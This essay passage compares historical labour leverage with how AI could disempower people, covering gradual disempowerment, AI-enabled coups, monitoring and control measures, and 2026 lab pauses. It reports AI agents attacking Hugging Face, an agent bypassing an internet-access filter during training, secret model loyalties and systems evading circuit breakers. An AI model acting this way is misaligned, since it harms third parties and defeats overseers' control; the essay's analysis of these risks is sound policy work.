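After the London booksellers lost their monopoly, they asked Parliament for something in its place. The copyright act of 1710 gave the author of a new book, or whoever bought the rights, the exclusive right to print it for fourteen years, and for another fourteen if the author was still alive. Anyone could now own a press, but they needed the copyright owner's permission to print a protected book. Copyright was much easier to enforce than licensing because each owner had a reason to look for pirates. But the act did not cover Ireland, so Dublin printers legally reprinted London books until 1801.

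### The mill and its spinners

Factory owners controlled production because they owned the machines, so they didn't need a charter. Workers could influence how owners used the machines by refusing to work, as long as the machines wouldn't run without workers.

English handloom weavers lost their bargaining power when power looms could do their work, because a strike by people whose job a machine already does costs the mill very little. Some textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines instead. In 1812 Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, thinks it is hardly fair to blame the Luddites for losing, because both the economics of the machines and the state were against them.

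The men who ran spinning mules, large machines that took strength and judgement to operate, did much better. They struck so often in the 1820s that manufacturers around Manchester asked the engineer Richard Roberts for a mule that would run by itself. He patented one in 1825 and improved it in 1830. The owners had used their control over the next generation of machines to try to weaken the workers who ran the current one. But the economic historian William Lazonick found in *Industrial Relations and Technical Change* (1979) that the spinners kept much of their position for decades. They recruited and supervised their own assistants, and most employers preferred to keep this arrangement.

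Workers can lose most of their leverage long before a machine can do their job as well as they can. Suppose a mill sells £500 of yarn a week and spends £300 on cotton and coal and £100 on its spinners' wages, which leaves the owner £100. If the spinners strike, he loses that £100. Now suppose new machines let untrained workers produce four fifths as much yarn for £80 in wages. During a strike, the owner sells £400 of yarn, spends £240 on cotton and coal and £80 on wages, and keeps £80. The strike now costs him £20 a week instead of £100, so the spinners have lost four fifths of their leverage, even though they still produce more than their replacements and he would still rather employ them.

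Workers' leverage also depends on where in the production process they work. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan. One plant held the heavy steel dies used to press sheet metal into bodies for several makes of car. The strikers were a small part of the company's workforce, but by early February General Motors was building hardly any cars, and after 44 days it recognised their union. Michigan's governor also helped the strikers by refusing to use troops to clear the buildings. A governor with the views of 1812 might have sent troops in and ended the strike within hours.

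### If institutions stop needing people

Whole societies may depend on the same kind of leverage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they could not run without them. The argument resembles Critch's production web, but it gives more attention to governments. It has four main premises:

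1. Institutions serve people partly because they need their work, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Competition will push institutions to use the substitute, even if their leaders would rather not.
4. As people lose influence in one area, they become less able to defend it in others, until they cannot get it back.

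This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone. A government that collects its revenue from automated companies and polices the streets with machines has less to fear from a general strike.

Oil-dependent countries are the usual evidence for the first premise. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states, which earn most of their income from resources and so have little reason to look after their citizens. It claims that most of these citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have given citizens free health care, cheap fuel and many public jobs. But the citizens have had very little say in who governs them, which is closer to what Kulveit and his co-authors have in mind, since people could be powerless even while living comfortably.

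Norway also earns a great deal from oil. It was already a democracy when it found the oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So institutions that people built while their work was needed can survive a large income from another source. Norway is only a partial test, because it still needs its workers.

Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. After the Black Death, English landowners were desperate for labourers, and wages eventually rose despite laws against it. In later centuries, landlords in much of eastern Europe were also short of labour, but they tied the peasants to the land. The first premise seems right if it means that being needed gives people some power when they can also refuse, but it is too simple without that condition.

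On the second premise, economists would point out that when machines make something cheap, people move to work that machines can't yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to continue with AI, leaving people with work even if every present job were automated. They may be right about jobs, but judging by the mill, people could keep their jobs and still lose much of their leverage. If officials could walk out without causing much trouble, the state would have less reason to listen to them, even if it still paid them.

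The third premise is that people won't organise to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this implausible. He complains that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out protest, political conflict, and people who dislike being pushed towards a machine. He also thinks that large upheavals may come before the technology does, because people act on what they expect. A sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it will. In the same way, the belief that AI is about to take over most work could produce strikes and new political parties while people still hold most of the jobs.

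This is a good criticism of any scenario in which society declines without opposition. It also suggests that timing matters, because people who resist early can still strike. But opposition only slows or stops the decline if it sometimes succeeds, and the Luddites resisted early and failed.

An online essay, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks whether people could deal with such problems as they emerge, and whether handing decisions to AI is bad in the first place. It suggests that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that an AI system that shared our aims might give us more effective control over events. This argument has some merit, since a client with a good lawyer has more control over his affairs than one without. But the client can dismiss his lawyer, and Kulveit and his co-authors worry about arrangements that nobody can end.

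The fourth premise is the hardest to assess, because people would presumably still have the vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a form of company, the "A-corp", through which the law could deal with AI agents. It considers the objection that successful A-corps would accumulate wealth at people's expense, and replies that people will be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. It also concedes that an owner might find it profitable to let an AI system use some of the company's assets for the system's own goals, as a kind of salary.

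But legal authority can outlast real influence. The British monarch must still approve every act of Parliament, and none has refused since 1708. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how the same could happen to everyone. People could be numerous and prosperous, and keep all their formal powers, but be unable in practice to set objectives or challenge decisions. The paper would count this as permanent only if people also had no realistic way to regain their influence. That condition is demanding, and the history of voting gives some reason to doubt it would be met, since most people who can vote today descend from people who couldn't.

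A commenter on *The many paths to permanent disempowerment* thinks critics could fairly call the problem an old one. Even a large majority of citizens can't reliably get a company to switch off a data centre today, because the law protects the company, and AI has so far had little to do with how concentrated power is. This seems a fair description of the present, but it doesn't tell us much about a future in which companies no longer need employees, as they do now.

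If the argument is right, governments should act while they still have an incentive to spend revenue on their citizens, and the paper on token taxes recommends taxing AI use now for this reason. But a state that relies on a token tax gets its income from machines, much as a rentier state gets it from oil, so the tax could pay for people's needs without increasing their leverage over the government. Paying the money to citizens by right, as Alaska does with part of its oil income, would help somewhat, because a government that wanted to stop would have to take something away from every voter.

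### Control at the point of use

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in the people who use AI. They think society has options besides leaving safety to a well-trained model and having a person approve everything it does. If a person must approve everything, either they start approving things without checking them or their firm loses to a less careful competitor.

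Engineers have other ways to control dangerous systems. Auditors can test a system before release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can alert a person when something unusual happens. A circuit breaker can stop the system when a measurement passes a set limit. Under the rule of least privilege, the system gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising systems in these ways and specifying exactly what people want done.

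They also think that competition threatens safety less than Kulveit's third premise suggests. Companies in mining, meatpacking and aviation all cut corners on safety until regulators made them bear the cost. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than its rivals. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence to operate and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously poor, had to sell its self-driving unit.

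Social media companies copied one another's addictive feeds, and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is harder to prove that a feed caused a particular harm than to identify whose car hit somebody.

AI laboratories have problems of both kinds. An agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves evidence that investigators can trace. A small flaw that a model passes on to its successors would be much more like the feeds, because people might not be able to tell which later harms it had caused. Market pressure would probably do more about the break-in than the flaw.

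Who controls the result depends heavily on whether AI will become far more capable than people who have AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor think it won't. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees, and also disputes their claims that AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning its aims with their own. If the critics are right, a circuit breaker may not help much, because a system that knew about it could find a way around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a reasonable limit for one essay, but military AI could reduce a state's need for soldiers, which is one of the oldest reasons states have had to bargain with their people.

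Their policy follows from where they place control. They want society to become resilient enough to absorb harm, and they oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares AI with nuclear weapons, which need enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck because the methods are well known and rivals can match the best models within months. They recall that the US government once tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts, which were impossible to count, unlike London's printing presses in 1637.

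This is convincing for finished models, which people can copy as easily as any other file, but less so for the next frontier model. Training one takes a very large data centre full of advanced chips, which is at least as hard to hide as a printing shop and much harder to move. Governments may therefore have little control over the use of released models but much more over the production of new ones.

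### A few owners

Other writers expect a few people to keep control, rather than everyone losing it together. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how the head of an AI company, a head of state or a military official could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

*AI-enabled coups* starts from a point close to Kulveit's. Its summary notes that even dictators now depend on other people to fight and run the offices. These people sometimes refuse, but machines that did the soldiers' work might not. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, for example, commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin and his supporters were holding out, and the coup collapsed within days.

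Somebody inside a laboratory might also give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appeared to serve the public while serving one person. If the model then helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on. Davidson and colleagues therefore want laboratories to audit their models for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share their best systems with several outside groups. They also want governments to buy critical systems from more than one independent supplier.

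Narayanan and Kapoor would agree with much of this, since they too think that concentrated power is a bigger problem than accidents. But they admit that spreading powerful AI more widely has a downside if they are wrong about its nature. Releasing models openly weakens a would-be monopolist but also makes a dangerous system harder to recall. People who mainly fear a coup will want many holders of powerful AI, rather than the few preferred by people who mainly fear losing control of the AI itself.

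The essay on gradual disempowerment that defends handing decisions to AI offers a guess, without data, that such scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power, or than a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. Gradual disempowerment and concentration of power also depend on whether the owner of an AI company can still pause without losing the business, which people can partly observe. If the owner can, they have real power over the rest of us; otherwise they are subordinate too.

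### What happened in 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its own production process twice in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and gets a score. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that the pause lasted two weeks and affected training for models that OpenAI meant to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

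The second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI's later figures show agents working on research tasks in October, so either the pause soon ended or other models kept working.

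The training stopped when managers decided to stop it, which is strong evidence against the idea that AI development already runs by itself. But the managers had to know that something was wrong, and in July they found out late. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, and OpenAI didn't work out until the 20th that its own agents were probably responsible.

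It is also unclear how strongly the pauses show that OpenAI could resist competition. Agents that break into other companies are a legal and commercial danger to their owner, so OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop. A better test would be a pause to prevent harm that fell mainly on other people. Two weeks is also a short time, and a company that could easily pause for that long might still be unable to pause for two years.

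Anthropic's conduct suggests that competition does matter. In February it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models improve. In the older policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthropic was saying that it would slow down or pause if its global competitors verifiably did the same.

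A company would say this whether competition really kept it from slowing down or it just wanted a respectable reason to continue. In Anthropic's favour, it has asked for a rule that would bind both it and its rivals, and it waits 14 days before using new models to improve later ones, regardless of what others do. Competition seems to allow short delays but make long ones very hard to promise.

Other companies have different aims. The same article reports that Elon Musk of xAI said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as each Grok model helped to build the next. He thought full automation might come by the end of the year, and no later than 2027. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI has promised systems that stay within limits, without a high degree of autonomy. OpenAI said whether to proceed should depend on "informed democratic choices", though it still values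 the goal because an automated researcher could also work on safety. If Musk is willing to go ahead and Suleyman is not, competition could determine whether companies proceed, without a democratic choice.

The AI employees' July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", tried to deal with this problem by asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) assess the letter in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington policy research group. They divide it into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would carry serious risks, and that being able to pace it is a good response. They find evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but say people understand much less about how far this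 will speed up AI development or how dangerous it will be. They still think some preparation is worthwhile.

Its 23 recommendations are modest. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, a small sum compared with the billions that one leading model can cost. It also wants clearer roles for government agencies, better intelligence on foreign AI development, and faster work on verification technology. Verification may matter most, because Anthropic's offer to pause depends on being able to verify what its competitors are doing, and two governments that distrust each other would each need a way to check how the other used its chips without learning all its secrets.

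Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, supported the plan in his newsletter, Import AI (2026). He compared it to fitting a car with pedals and sensors so that people could change course or slow down in a crisis. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust government action that restricts people in advance, burdens those who didn't cause the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. Most items on IFP's list do none of these. An enforced slowdown would restrict companies in advance. But the usual complaint that such rules punish toolmakers for what criminals do would be weaker, because a laboratory's own agents did the damage in July.

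In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators who work inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match this. Both companies could do this without waiting for a rival. An evaluator inside the laboratory could also examine how a company makes its next model.

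Later that month President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) describes internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Stationers' Company also policed its own trade, but its officers had a legal right to enter a shop and seize the type. They were keen to use that right because unlicensed printers were taking their business. An AI company has no comparable power over a rival that ignores the accord.

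In RAND's October paper, Sarma and colleagues warn that AI systems doing research inside a laboratory have the same access as a trusted employee to its most sensitive code, data and models. An outsider who took control of one could subtly influence later models without stealing anything. The researchers look for policies that would work whether AI research speeds up a lot or a little. Mandatory reporting on how much of the research AI does would be a natural first step, because it would be useful on almost any view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour transparency.

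### Who can withhold what

These proposals would give governments more control than they have now. Other people already hold things that laboratories need:

| Input | Who can withhold it | What weakens their position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers, and governments that control exports | They profit from selling, and chips already sold keep running |
| Power and land | Utilities, local and national governments | A company can build elsewhere |
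| Money | Investors and customers | Each is one of many |
| Data | Writers, publishers, experts and users | Companies have already copied most of the older material |
| Research judgement | Researchers | Rivals can hire them, and models may acquire it |
| Legal permission | Governments | They fear falling behind other countries |

Control over AI computing is most concentrated in chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines for printing the finest circuits on the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips. If either stopped supplying, the growth of AI computing would slow sharply, though existing data centres would keep working for years. A power company could act much faster, but only against the data centres it serves.

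The companies in the best position to slow AI down have little wish to, because they earn their money by supplying it. They will probably use their leverage to charge higher prices instead. Governments can override them, as the United States did when it restricted chip exports to China. Those restrictions were meant to keep a rival behind, and they gave Americans no more say over what American laboratories build.

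People who wrote the books, articles and web pages in the training data have the least control over the result. Williams cites a study in which Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel found that paying people to produce this material would be the largest expense in making a large model. Most of it cost the companies almost nothing. Williams puts the money going to its creators in the low billions of dollars, mainly from the $1.5 billion settlement of a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. He compares the companies' use of this material to the enclosure of common land in England, where landowners turned shared fields into private property.

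The comparison isn't exact, because a scientist can still read a paper after a model has trained on it, whereas a villager couldn't graze a cow on land someone else had hedged off. But the scientist may have less leverage, since villagers could tear down the hedge, while nobody can remove a paper from a model that has already learned from it. Experts and users have more to bargain with because laboratories still want new answers and records of real work.

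Customers and voters have a great deal of power together and almost none separately. A company can ignore one cancelled subscription, but it would worry if a million subscribers cancelled in the same month. To do that, the subscribers would need something to organise around, like the grocers who both wanted to close on Sundays. For voters, a law can serve that purpose, which is one reason to care whether legislatures can still act before they lose the incentive that Kulveit and his co-authors describe.

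Researchers are few enough to organise themselves. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. The board reinstated him within five days. The employees used their leverage to protect the company's leadership, and many had valuable shares at stake, so they may not take the same risk to slow the company down. Those who signed the July letter asked the government to act but did not threaten to stop work.

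The researchers' bargaining position may not last. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could miss that date by years, but the laboratories are working directly on replacing the judgement that makes their researchers hard to lose, as the Manchester manufacturers once worked on replacing their spinners. The spinners' case suggests that even a replacement worse than the researchers would be enough if it could get the company through a strike.
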